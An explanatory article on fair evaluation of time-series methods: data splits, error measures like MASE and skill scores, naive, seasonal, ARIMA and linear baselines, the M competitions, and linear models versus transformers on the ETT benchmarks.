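# Simple baselines for complex time-series models, and how to compare the two fairly

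## Time-series tasks, error measures and simple baselines

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the hourly load on an electricity grid, the daily sales of a shop, or the voltage of a heartbeat. The order carries information. The load at nine o'clock helps to predict the load at ten, and shuffling the voltages of a heartbeat destroys its pattern.

Time-series research has three main tasks. Forecasting means predicting future values. Classification means labeling a whole series, such as "healthy" or "arrhythmia". Anomaly detection means looking for points or stretches that do not fit the rest, such as odd vibrations in a pump that is about to fail. Researchers have published many methods for each task, including many neural networks, and a typical paper has a table in which the new method has the lowest error.

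The value of that table depends on the other rows in it. A baseline is a method that researchers run alongside a new one for comparison. Some of the most useful baselines for time series are decades old and fit in a line of code. Authors often leave them out, and when someone later adds them, the new method sometimes turns out to be no better than the baseline, or much worse.

### The tasks in more detail

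Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, define the basic forecasting problem as predicting the next $H$ values, $\hat y_{T+1}, \dots, \hat y_{T+H}$, from the past values $y_1, \dots, y_T$. $H$ is the horizon, and $T$, the last known point, is the forecast origin. Most machine-learning models use only the most recent past values, called the look-back window. A model that predicts the next 96 hours from the last 336 has a horizon of 96 and a look-back window of 336. A model may also use other series, such as air temperature when forecasting electricity load.

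In classification, each example is a complete series with a label, and the method learns from these examples how to label new series. Most of this work uses the UCR archive, a public collection that began in 2002 with 16 datasets and had grown to 128 by 2018. One of its datasets contains recordings of an actor's hand moving from rest into a gun pose and back, and the classifier has to tell an older actor from a younger one.

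Anomaly detection is harder to define and evaluate, because what counts as normal depends on the application and few datasets have reliable labels. A common approach is to forecast the next value and flag the actual value if it is far from the forecast. Any forecasting baseline can therefore also serve as a baseline for anomaly detection.

### Splitting the data

Researchers in all three fields divide their data into three parts. They fit a model's parameters on the training data and choose settings, such as the length of the look-back window, on the validation data. The test data come last, and they give an unbiased estimate of future performance only if nobody has used them to make choices about the model.

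For classification, a random split usually works because each series is a separate example and the order of recording doesn't matter. The UCR archive supplies one fixed split per dataset, but on a small dataset, one differently classified series can produce a visible gap between methods. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) therefore recommend pooling the training and test sets and drawing many new splits. They advise keeping the original sizes and class proportions, using the same splits for every method, and including the supplied split as the first. Random resampling can, however, undo a split that was designed to keep related series together. In a dataset for detecting fraudulent alcohol, the archive's maintainers kept all recordings of any one bottle on the same side of the split, since otherwise a classifier could score well by recognising bottles.

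Random splits are usually unsuitable for forecasting. Shuffling the days of a series can put Wednesday and Friday in the training data and Thursday in the test data. The model then fills a gap between known values, which is easier than the real task of predicting the future. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) add in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that an unlucky shuffle could put every Sunday in the test set, leaving the model none to learn from. However, they say random splits can be valid for a model that predicts only from a fixed number of past values, provided that the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and the model's errors show no leftover correlation. With a very short series, this may be the best option.

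Forecasting models need to be tested with a split that respects time. The simplest is a fixed origin, where the model trains on everything up to one date and is scored on its forecasts of what follows. This gives only one forecast for each step of the horizon, and the test period may be unusual, such as Christmas. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that with only one origin, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can let a poor model beat a more suitable one.

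Rolling-origin evaluation tests a model on forecasts from successive start dates. With three years of daily sales, for example, the model trains on the first two years and forecasts the next 28 days. The origin then moves forward 28 days, so that the period just tested becomes part of the known past, and the model forecasts again. The third year yields thirteen such forecasts, and their average error depends much less on any one month. The training data can grow with each step (an expanding window), which suits short series, or keep a constant length by dropping the oldest values (a rolling window). Classical methods are usually refitted at every origin, while large machine-learning models mostly take in the new values as inputs and are retrained only occasionally.

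A forecast must use no data from after its origin, even in preprocessing. Hewamalage and colleagues show how easily preprocessing can break this rule. They simulated a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, so no method can truly beat a forecast that repeats the last value. They then split the series into slow and fast waves and forecast each part. When they redid the split at each origin, the method's root mean squared error was 5.65, against 3.46 for repeating the last value. When they split the whole series once, before dividing it into training and test data, the error fell to 3.12. The slow waves had brought information from later dates into the inputs, which is one form of leakage.

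### Two naive forecasts

The last-value forecast, which forecasters also call the naive or persistence forecast, repeats the latest observation for the whole horizon:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T.$$

The last-value forecast is the best possible forecast for a random walk. In another simulation by Hewamalage and colleagues, it had a root mean squared error of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. Exchange rates and share prices behave much like random walks, so it would be remarkable for a model to beat the last-value forecast on them repeatedly in fair tests. Beating it on hourly electricity load means very little, because it ignores the daily cycle, the trend and all history older than one hour.

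The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. With a season of $m$ steps,

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-mk},$$

where $k$ is the smallest whole number for which $mk \ge h$. The forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's value. As the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains, the last-value forecast always lags behind a seasonal series, and the average of the whole history comes out too low in the high season and too high in the low one. The seasonal naive forecast avoids both faults. It still makes no use of a trend, of anything that happened since the last cycle (a heatwave that began yesterday, say), or of a second cycle longer than the first. A model that beats it on strongly seasonal data has at least learned more than the calendar.

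### Measuring the error

Two measures dominate machine-learning papers on forecasting, mean squared error and mean absolute error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}(y_{T+i}-\hat y_{T+i})^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}|y_{T+i}-\hat y_{T+i}|.$$

Lower is better for both MSE and MAE. MSE squares each error, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. The best forecast also depends on the measure, because the mean of the possible outcomes minimises MSE and the median minimises MAE. The mean and median can be far apart for lopsided data, such as sales of a product that sells nothing on most days.

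Neither number means much by itself. An MAE of 10 is good for a series that averages 1,000 and dreadful for one that averages 1. Dividing each error by the actual value looks like the obvious repair, but it fails whenever the actual value is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, ran into this with quite ordinary data, including the monthly returns of Disney shares and the sales of a lubricant. On their example series most of the established scale-free measures came out infinite or undefined somewhere. Their proposal, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the MAE by the error that a naive forecast makes on the training data:

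$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}|y_{T+i}-\hat y_{T+i}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

MASE divides a forecast's error by the error of a naive forecast on the training period. That naive forecast is the last-value forecast one step ahead when $m=1$, and the seasonal naive forecast when $m$ is the season length. A MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean a forecast is worse than naive, though people often read it that way. With $m=1$, the denominator covers only one step ahead, while the numerator may cover 720. A long-range forecast can therefore have a MASE of 3 and still be far better than the last-value forecast over the same 720 steps.

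The skill score makes the comparison on the test data themselves. If $E$ is the model's error and $E_b$ the baseline's,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E}{E_b}.$$

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes the skill score as a forecast's gain over the reference, divided by the gain a perfect forecast would bring. Since a perfect forecast has zero error, this is $(E_b - E)/E_b = 1 - E/E_b$, where $E$ is the model's error and $E_b$ the baseline's. A score of 0.2 means the model removes a fifth of the baseline's error, and a negative score means the baseline was better. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, reports skill scores next to win rates. AutoGluon, the software project that hosts its leaderboard, gives sample output for the accompanying library in which the seasonal naive forecast scores exactly 0 because it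 is the reference, and an automatically tuned ARIMA model scores 0.113.

A small example shows how much that reference matters. A series with a season of four has the history 10, 20, 30, 40, 12, 22, 32, 42, and its next four values are 14, 24, 34, 44.

The last-value forecast is 42 for all four periods. It misses by 28, 18, 8 and 2, so its MAE is 56/4 = 14. The seasonal naive forecast is 12, 22, 32, 42, which misses by 2 each time, for an MAE of 2. Suppose a complex model has an MAE of 4. Its MASE can be scaled by either the average absolute change from one value to the next in the history, which is 88/7, or about 12.57, or the average absolute change from one season to the next, which is 2.

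| Forecast | MAE | MASE, last-value yardstick | MASE, seasonal yardstick | Skill against last value | Skill against seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 14 | 1.11 | 7 | 0% | −600% |
| Mean of the history (26) | 10 | 0.80 | 5 | 29% | −400% |
| Complex model | 4 | 0.32 | 2 | 71% | −100% |
| Seasonal naive | 2 | 0.16 | 1 | 86% | 0% |

A paper that ran only the last-value forecast could truthfully report that its model cut the error by 71% and had a MASE of 0.32, even though the model has twice the error of copying last season. Adding the mean of the history as a second baseline would not expose the problem, because the mean is also a flat forecast, and no flat forecast gets an MAE below 10 on these four values.

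### Forecasting baselines with fitted parameters

The naive forecasts estimate nothing. The next step up is exponential smoothing, which keeps a running level $\ell_t$ and corrects it a little with each observation:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_{T+h} = \ell_T.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Unrolling the formula gives weights of $\alpha$ on the latest value, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on the one before, $\alpha(1-\alpha)^2$ on the one before that, and so on. At $\alpha = 1$ the method is the last-value forecast, and a small $\alpha$ spreads the weight over a long history. The course text *Exponential Smoothing* places the method between the mean of all past values, which is steady but can be badly off target, and the last value, which is up to date but noisy. Fuller versions add a slope and a set of seasonal corrections, each with its own smoothing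 parameter.

Exponential smoothing models each series separately, so it cannot use information from related series. It also cannot use outside variables like the weather, and its usual form handles only one seasonal cycle. Hourly electricity load has both daily and weekly cycles, so a new model may beat a well-fitted exponential smoothing model on it only because the new model handles both.

Autoregression predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous $p$ values:

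$$\hat y_{t+1} = c + \phi_1 y_t + \phi_2 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p+1}.$$

To fit a linear autoregression, one slides a window along the history and records a row for each position, with $p$ consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the target. A series of length $T$ gives $T-p$ rows, from which ordinary least squares estimates the coefficients. To forecast more than one step ahead, the model uses its own forecasts as inputs, so early errors can grow.

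In the example above, a regression that uses only the value four steps back has four rows to learn from: 10 led to 12, 20 to 22, 30 to 32 and 40 to 42. It fits them exactly with a weight of 1 and a constant of 2, and it forecasts 14, 24, 34 and 44 without error. Real data are noisier, but the example shows that the seasonal naive forecast, which beat the complex model, was itself easy to improve on.

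ARIMA extends autoregression in two ways. It can replace the series by its successive differences before fitting, which removes a drifting level, and it can include recent forecast errors among the inputs. Hewamalage and colleagues argue that ARIMA's ability to handle series whose behaviour drifts comes only from the differencing, which anyone can apply before training any model, though machine-learning papers sometimes treat this ability as special to ARIMA. Plain ARIMA has no seasonal part, but seasonal versions add lags and differences at the seasonal distance. Both autoregression and ARIMA are linear, so neither can represent a rule such as "cold raises demand only on working days". If a new model clearly beats a suitable autoregression, that suggests it has learned such a rule or uses inputs the autoregression did not have.

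A linear map from the look-back window does the whole horizon in one go. With $L$ past values in a vector $x$, it computes

$$\hat y = Wx + b,$$

where $W$ has one row of weights for each future step. There is no feeding back of forecasts, so errors do not accumulate that way. The map also contains simpler baselines as special cases. Put a single 1 in each row of $W$, at the position one season earlier, and it is the seasonal naive forecast, as long as the window is at least a season long. Put $1/L$ everywhere and it is the average of the window. Beating it is therefore a more demanding test than beating any of those. Single-layer models of this type outperformed several transformers, the neural-network design behind language models, on the standard long-horizon datasets.

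The linear map cannot model interactions between its inputs or use information from before the window. The usual version, which treats each series separately, also cannot use information from the other series. When a larger model does better, these limits may explain why, once simpler explanations such as a longer window or more careful tuning have been ruled out.

### Classification baselines

In *Never a Dull Moment*, Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023) propose about the simplest classifier that still uses the values in each series. It reduces each series to two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of its values. A linear classifier then separates the classes with straight lines in the plane of those two numbers.

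Shuffling the values of a series does not change its mean or standard deviation, so the classifier cannot use rhythm, trend, shape or anything else that depends on order. If it does well, the problem did not need time-series methods. In the gun-pose dataset, for instance, the younger actor is shorter, and the mean and spread of the hand's position are lower. Matching this classifier is no evidence that a complex method has learned how the hand moves. A method that beats it has used something beyond level and spread, though possibly something unrelated to order, such as how lopsided the values are. Many researchers first rescale every series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes the two features identical for all classes, so the classifier can only guess. Level and spread also depend on calibration, so moving the camera a little closer could ruin a perfect score.

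Nearest-neighbour classification uses the full sequence. To label a new series, it measures the distance to every training series and copies the label of the closest. Euclidean distance compares points at the same position in each series, so it is a poor measure when two series have the same shape with slightly different timing.

Dynamic time warping lets points pair with earlier or later ones. For series $a$ and $b$, one fills a table whose cell $D(i,j)$ holds the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ points of $a$ with the first $j$ points of $b$:

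$$D(i,j) = (a_i-b_j)^2 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

The last cell gives the distance, usually after a square root. For example, the Euclidean distance between $a = (0,0,1,0)$ and $b = (0,1,0,0)$ is $\sqrt{2}$, although both contain the same bump. With warping, the first two zeros of $a$ pair with the first zero of $b$, the bumps pair with each other, and the last zero of $a$ pairs with the last two zeros of $b$, so the distance is 0.

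Unlimited warping can produce absurd matches, so practitioners limit how far apart paired points may lie. This limit, called the window, is a percentage of the series length, and a window of 0% gives Euclidean distance. For the scores that accompany the UCR archive, Dau and colleagues choose the window using only the training data. They test each width by classifying every training series using all the others, then keep the width with the lowest error, choosing the smallest if there is a tie. Widths above 20% are rarely needed.

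The nearest-neighbour baseline cannot weight one part of a series more than another. Points in a short, informative bump count no more than points in a long stretch of noise, and a pattern that can occur anywhere in the recording will often fall outside the window. Beating the baseline also proves little unless someone has tuned it. Dau and colleagues consider beating it on some datasets necessary but not sufficient for publishing a new method, because smoothing the data first or letting several neighbours vote often closes most of the gap.

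### Chance levels, ablations and benchmarks

Three other terms sit close to "baseline", and papers blur them.

A chance level is the score that guessing would get, such as 25% with four equally common classes. It is harder to set when classes are unequal. Henderson and colleagues worked on brain scans from 118 healthy people and 48 people with schizophrenia, so a program that always answered "healthy" would be right 71% of the time. They instead reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class and gives the same program 50%. Beating chance shows that the data hold some signal about the classes, but a comparison with a simple baseline is needed to tell whether extracting it takes a complicated model.

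In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of their own method and measure what changes. Dau and colleagues discuss several papers that classified series after a wavelet transform, which describes a signal at several scales at once, and credited the multi-scale view for their better accuracy. On one simulated dataset, nearest-neighbour classification had an error rate of 0.148 on the raw data and 0.05 on a wavelet version with 32 coefficients. Averaging the series in 32 blocks, which involves only one scale, also gave 0.05, so the gain came from smoothing. An ablation like this can identify which part of a method improves its accuracy, but a method can have clear ablation results and still be less accurate than a one-line forecast.

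A benchmark is a set of datasets with agreed splits and error measures, such as the UCR archive or *fev-bench*. In the forecasting literature, "benchmark" can also mean a baseline. For example, Hewamalage and colleagues call the last-value forecast "the naïve benchmark".

### Weak and strong baselines

Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, treated testing a method against reasonable alternatives as the foundation of evaluation. The difficulty is deciding which alternatives are reasonable. A baseline is strong if it is a simple method that suits the data and that the researchers have tuned as carefully as their new one, and weak if it fails to meet either condition.

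The paper that introduced Informer, a transformer for long-horizon forecasting, won an outstanding paper award at the AAAI conference in 2021 and is the standard example of using the wrong baseline for the data. It compared Informer with ARIMA, a classical statistical model, but used a version without seasonality on hourly series with strong daily cycles. On one of the ETT datasets, which record electricity-transformer data, ARIMA had an MSE of 0.659 at a horizon of 720 hours and Informer had 0.269, a skill score of 59%. Hewamalage and colleagues then ran ARIMA with added sine and cosine inputs that follow the daily and yearly cycles, and its MSE was 0.140. Against that baseline Informer's skill score is about −92%, so the better baseline reverses the result, as in the toy example. On a second dataset, of electricity consumption, the order was the same, with an MSE of 1.370 for plain ARIMA,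 0.582 for Informer and 0.433 for the seasonal model.

A strong baseline need not be sophisticated. The paper introducing Autoformer, another transformer from 2021, reported results on daily exchange rates up to 720 days ahead but did not include the last-value forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues added it and found it more accurate than Autoformer at all four horizons, with an MSE of 0.817 against Autoformer's published 1.447 at the longest. The simplest baseline is the strong one for exchange rates, and the seasonal ARIMA that beat Informer would be an odd choice there.

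The other way to get a weak baseline is to choose a good method but put too little effort into running it. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, advises readers to ask which statistical methods were used in a paper, how they were tuned, and whether they had the same advantages as in the studies that established their reputations. A classical method that earned its reputation as an average of several models should not be run as a single model. This failing is harder to spot than Informer's because the table lists the right method.

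TS-Arena's *Statistical Baselines*, the guide to the reference methods on a public forecasting leaderboard, treats a pretrained model that loses to the seasonal naive forecast as almost certainly set up wrongly or fed bad data. That is a sensible first guess for seasonal series. But when a series is close to a random walk, the last-value forecast is close to the best possible, so even a correctly configured model can lose to it slightly.

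### What counts as simple

We have not yet defined "simple", and the obvious definitions conflict. Parameter count is a poor measure. A linear map from 336 past values to 96 future ones has 32,256 weights, yet people generally call it simple. Dynamic time warping has only one setting, but it has to compare each new series with the whole training set.

ROCKET, a classifier that Angus Dempster, François Petitjean and Geoffrey Webb published in 2020, is harder to label as simple or complex. It slides 10,000 small filters with random weights along each series. From each filter it keeps two numbers, the largest response and the share of positions with a positive response. A linear classifier is then trained on the resulting 20,000 features, which takes seconds on a small dataset. The method has too many features to count as simple, and a doctor could not easily follow its decisions, but it is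 simple to fit because only the linear classifier is trained.

A pretrained forecasting model is very simple to use. Its developers train it once on a large collection of series, and a user can then give it new data and get forecasts without further training. Hyndman considers this a real change in how organisations produce forecasts. However, the original training costs money, and each use requires computing, adds delay and often depends on an outside supplier.

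A workable test for a simple baseline is whether someone can fit it from scratch, on the dataset at hand, in a short time on an ordinary computer. ROCKET passes this test and a pretrained model does not. A baseline should show how much a new method gains from its extra computation, and it can't do that if much of its own computation happened in pretraining and goes uncounted. A pretrained model also uses information from other series, possibly including the test series, while ROCKET uses only the training data. However, fitting seasonal ARIMA separately to thousands of long series may take longer than one pass through a small pretrained model. If only running time matters, the pretrained model is a sensible alternative to include alongside a seasonal naive forecast, with its computation reported.

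ROCKET passes the test, but it is not the right baseline for every question. If a compute-intensive neural network fails to beat ROCKET, training the network brought no benefit on that dataset. But a good ROCKET score can't show whether the dataset needs time-series methods at all, because ROCKET's filters respond to order. To test that, use a baseline built only on the mean and standard deviation of each series, which ignore order.

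## Linear and statistical methods against deep forecasting networks

### The M competitions

The M competitions are public forecasting contests that the researcher Spyros Makridakis started in the early 1980s. The organisers publish a collection of time series with the last part of each withheld, then score everyone's forecasts of that part. They also run and score simple methods themselves, so competitors can't leave out the baselines or run them badly.

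In the first three M competitions, simple methods and averages of several methods were about as accurate as sophisticated ones. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes this as the usual finding in forecasting for many years. The fourth competition, M4, had more mixed results. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Eight of the 49 competitors used machine learning wholly or partly, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). Six of them used nothing else. None of those six beat the organisers' average of three simple methods, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted last-value forecast, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. But the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential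 smoothing with a neural network. He beat the benchmark by less than 10%, as the M3 winner had.

In the 2020 M5 competition, entrants forecast 28 days of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. They also received prices, a calendar of holidays and events, and the days on which stores accepted food-assistance payments. The 30,490 product-store series and their totals by product, store, state and category made up 42,840 series on 12 levels. The score was a squared-error variant of MASE, with each series weighted by its recent revenue.

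The organisers ran 24 reference methods. The best of them automatically picked an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store, then added up the forecasts to get the totals. Most of the 5,507 teams lost to this method, and more than half lost to the last-value forecast.

| Baseline in M5 | Share of teams that beat it | Share if each team's best submission had counted |
|---|---|---|
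| Last-value forecast | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 35.8% | 48.8% |
| Exponential smoothing, added up from product-store level | 7.5% | 12.2% |

The last column is higher because many teams chose the wrong one of their own submissions as their final entry. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that misleading validation scores led them to do so. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, concedes that some teams may also have lost interest after a first attempt. He adds that this would itself show that beating exponential smoothing takes more than assembling a standard machine-learning pipeline.

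The teams that beat the benchmark often did so by a wide margin. The winner, an undergraduate named YeonJun Im, had 22.4% less error. He averaged gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. The third-placed team averaged 43 recurrent neural networks and had 20.2% less error. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) interpret M5 as strong evidence that complex methods can be more accurate than simple ones, contrary to four decades of advice to keep methods simple. They note that it was the first such result.

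The size of the gain depends on the series. Across the top 50 teams, the average improvement over exponential smoothing was 40% on Walmart's total sales but 3% on the three most detailed levels, which hold 42,686 of the 42,840 series. Kolassa found that the winner beat exponential smoothing on 58.5% of series, and that exponential smoothing beat all five prize-winners on 19.3%. A method can still win by 22% overall because the score weights series by revenue and gives each of the 12 levels equal weight.

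M5 also gave the model types unequal information. Exponential smoothing was fitted to one sales history at a time, while the winning models learned from thousands of series at once and also used prices and holidays. Learning across series seems to help in general. In *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six other contests and found that ensembles of global models, which learn from many series, tended to beat local models, which are fitted to one. On the other hand, Kolassa points out that Walmart relies little on promotions, which makes its sales easier for exponential smoothing to forecast than those of most retailers.

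### Long-horizon forecasting after Informer

Machine-learning researchers meanwhile compared models on their own shared benchmark, with no organiser to supply the baselines. Its tasks date from the 2021 Informer paper. The standard set has nine datasets: four ETT datasets, electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and flu cases. Most papers forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead. Researchers first rescale each series in a dataset, called a channel, by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, so a forecast that always repeats the training mean has an MSE of roughly 1.

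A transformer's attention mechanism compares every time step with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the input length. Informer compared only a selection of steps, so its computation grew roughly in proportion to the length. It also produced the whole forecast horizon in one pass, whereas the original transformer produced one step at a time and fed each forecast back in, which lets errors build up. Autoformer and FEDformer followed in 2021 and 2022. Each reduced the computation in the attention step in a different way and reported a lower error in its own table.

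These papers mostly compared transformers with other networks, or with baselines as poorly matched as Informer's non-seasonal ARIMA. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) suspected that much of the improvement came from forecasting the whole horizon in one pass rather than from attention. To test this, they used a single linear layer, which also forecasts in one pass but has no attention.

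### The one-layer models

Zeng and colleagues' simplest model is the linear map $\hat y = Wx + b$ from the first section, and they also proposed two variants. *QuLTSF* (2024) later adapted the linear map into a quantum machine-learning model.

NLinear subtracts the last value $x_L$ from every value in the look-back window, applies the linear layer, and adds $x_L$ back:

$$\hat y = W(x - x_L\mathbf 1) + x_L\mathbf 1.$$

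DLinear splits the window into two parts. A moving average gives the trend, and subtracting the trend from the window leaves the seasonal part. Each part has its own linear layer, and the forecast is the sum of the two outputs. If the matrix $M$ takes the moving average, then

$$\hat y = W_{1}Mx + W_{2}(I-M)x.$$

In the figures that Saqur and colleagues collected, DLinear lost to the transformers FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer in only one of 16 cases, which covered four ETT datasets at four horizons each. The exception was ETTh2 at horizon 720, where DLinear had an MSE of 0.605, against 0.463 for FEDformer and 0.515 for Autoformer. On ETTh1 at horizon 96, DLinear had 0.375, against 0.395 for FEDformer, 0.449 for Autoformer and 0.865 for Informer. On the same dataset at horizon 720, DLinear had 0.472 and Informer 1.181, which is worse than one would expect from repeating the training mean.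 These figures average all seven channels, whereas the Informer figure of 0.269 in the first section is for forecasting a single channel.

Zeng and colleagues also argued that attention suits this task badly because it treats its inputs as an unordered set. Transformers add information about position separately, but they argued that this only partly makes up for the problem. Order matters more here than in language, since words carry much of a sentence's meaning even out of order, while a single temperature reading means little without its place in the sequence. The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, since a linear layer differs from a transformer in many other ways, including the number of parameters and the ease of training.

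Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, showed that several popular linear variants amount to ordinary linear regression. The algebra is short for DLinear. Its formula can be rewritten as

$$\hat y = \big[W_1M + W_2(I-M)\big]x,$$

and the bracket is just another matrix. Any single matrix $W$ can also be written this way by setting $W_1 = W_2 = W$. The split into trend and season therefore adds no forecasts that the plain linear layer could not already make. NLinear does impose a restriction, since its formula is a linear map whose weights in each row sum to 1. If the whole window moves up by 5, the forecast moves up by 5 too, which helps when the level of a series has drifted since training.

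In their experiments, the variants also learned nearly identical solutions. Linear regression with a squared-error loss has an exact solution, so it doesn't need to be trained in small steps like a neural network. The exact solution forecast better than the trained models in 72% of the test settings. Small gaps between linear models in published tables may therefore come mostly from differences in how well each one trained.

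### Why periodic data suit these models

A linear model whose window covers at least one season can forecast a repeating series perfectly, since it can reproduce the seasonal naive forecast. Adding a steady upward slope doesn't break this, because the model can measure the slope from two values a day apart. Autoregression can do the same for a smooth wave with only two past values, since any sine wave with frequency $\omega$ satisfies

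$$y_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,y_t - y_{t-1}.$$

A sum of $K$ such waves needs $2K$ past values, so a few dozen lags can carry a complicated daily shape forward indefinitely.

Real series also contain noise, and a longer window reduces its effect on the forecast. Suppose each value is a fixed daily pattern plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The seasonal naive forecast copies yesterday's noise, so its expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$. Averaging the same hour over $n$ past days lowers the error to $(1+1/n)\sigma^2$. A window of 96 hours covers four days and gives $1.25\sigma^2$. A window of 512 hours covers 21 days and gives about $1.05\sigma^2$, which is 16% less. A linear model can learn this average, and no model can get below $\sigma^2$ on such data, so a more complicated network can improve on it very little.

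Saqur and colleagues measured how strongly each channel in the ETT datasets correlates with its own past. The strongest repeating pattern often had a period of one day, which is 24 steps in the hourly data and 96 steps in the 15-minute data. For most channels the pattern was similar in the training and test periods, so a model could learn the daily cycle in training and still rely on it in the test.

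Linear models also have fairly clear weaknesses. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) shows, with theory and experiments, that linear maps learn periodic signals well but generally struggle with aperiodic ones and with datasets whose channels have different periods. According to Zeng and colleagues, a single linear layer also handles change points badly, where a series abruptly starts behaving differently. Saqur and colleagues argue that the standard datasets contain too little of this kind of behaviour to show whether deep networks handle it better.

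### Autoregression beside some twenty networks

Linear layers with one row of weights per future step are still fairly large. DLinear has about 484,000 weights with a 336-step window and a 720-step horizon. Plain autoregression needs far fewer because it predicts only the next value.

Many researchers had dismissed ARIMA. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to their use of automatic ARIMA software, which usually considers no more than about five past values. In hourly data, five values are too few to show a daily cycle. Xu and colleagues dropped the part of ARIMA that uses past forecast errors, ran the rest on a graphics processor, and allowed up to 512 past values. The resulting model has 513 coefficients, one for each past value plus a constant, and uses the same coefficients for every channel. On ETTh1 at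 horizon 96, its mean squared error was 0.358, against 0.646 for automatic ARIMA. On ETTm1, it was 0.299 against 1.131.

Saqur and colleagues put these results in a table with the published errors of about twenty networks. The excerpt below shows the hourly datasets. DLinear appears twice, once with the errors from its original paper and once with those from the later TimeMixer++ paper, the source of most of the network errors.

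| Dataset and horizon | Autoregression | DLinear, original | DLinear, from TimeMixer++ | iTransformer | TimeMixer++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 | **0.358** | 0.375 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.361 |
| ETTh1, 192 | **0.390** | 0.405 | 0.446 | 0.441 | 0.416 |
| ETTh1, 336 | **0.410** | 0.439 | 0.489 | 0.487 | 0.430 |
| ETTh1, 720 | **0.424** | 0.472 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.467 |
| ETTh2, 96 | **0.271** | 0.289 | 0.340 | 0.297 | 0.276 |
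| ETTh2, 192 | **0.334** | 0.383 | 0.482 | 0.380 | 0.342 |
| ETTh2, 336 | 0.361 | 0.448 | 0.591 | 0.428 | **0.346** |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.395 | 0.605 | 0.839 | 0.427 | **0.392** |

iTransformer, from 2024, applies attention across channels instead of across time steps. TimeMixer++, from 2025, combines patterns at several time scales. TimeMixer++ beats autoregression on ETTh2 at horizons 336 and 720, by 4% and by less than 1%. Autoregression has the lower error in the other 14 of the 16 ETT cases, including all eight on the 15-minute datasets. In the full table, two other models trained only on the dataset in question beat it on ETTm1, by 2% or less. DASHA, a convolutional network that Xu and colleagues found by automated search, does so at the three longer horizons, and the original DLinear does so at 192 and 720.

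Several pretrained models, which also learn from other series, beat autoregression in some cells, especially on ETTm1. SparseTSF, a 2024 model with under 1,000 parameters, has lower published errors than autoregression in six of the eight hourly cases. But when Saqur and colleagues ran SparseTSF themselves, its error on ETTh2 at horizon 720 was 0.383 instead of the published 0.307, so it still beat autoregression there, but by much less. Either way, SparseTSF is so small that its results support the case for simple methods.

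The 16 cases are also not fully independent. ETTh1 and ETTm1 record the same electricity transformer at hourly and 15-minute intervals, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 do the same for a second transformer. Autoregression therefore did well on two transformers, over one test period each. Its lead over TimeMixer++ at horizon 96 on ETTh1, 0.358 against 0.361, is too small to mean much by itself.

### How much of the lead comes from the look-back window

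The autoregression had up to 512 past values, while most of the networks seem to have had 96. The iTransformer results come from a paper that fixed the window at 96 steps, and the two DLinear columns suggest the same window for the rest. Zeng and colleagues ran DLinear with 336 past values and got an error of 0.375 on ETTh1 at horizon 96, while the TimeMixer++ figure for the same model is 0.397. On hourly data, 96 steps cover four days, too short to include the same hour last week, and on 15-minute data they cover only one day.

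The length of the input window matters a great deal for the comparison. DLinear's average error is 8% lower on ETTh1 and 23% lower on ETTh2 in the original version than in the later one. Autoregression leads TimeMixer++ by an average of 5.5% on ETTh1 and is level with it on ETTh2, so the longer window could account for all of the lead. The table also makes some networks look much worse than they need to. PatchTST, a transformer from 2022, has an MSE of 0.460 there for ETTh1 at horizon 96, but its original paper reports 0.370 with a 512-step window, which is a little better than DLinear and a little worse than autoregression.

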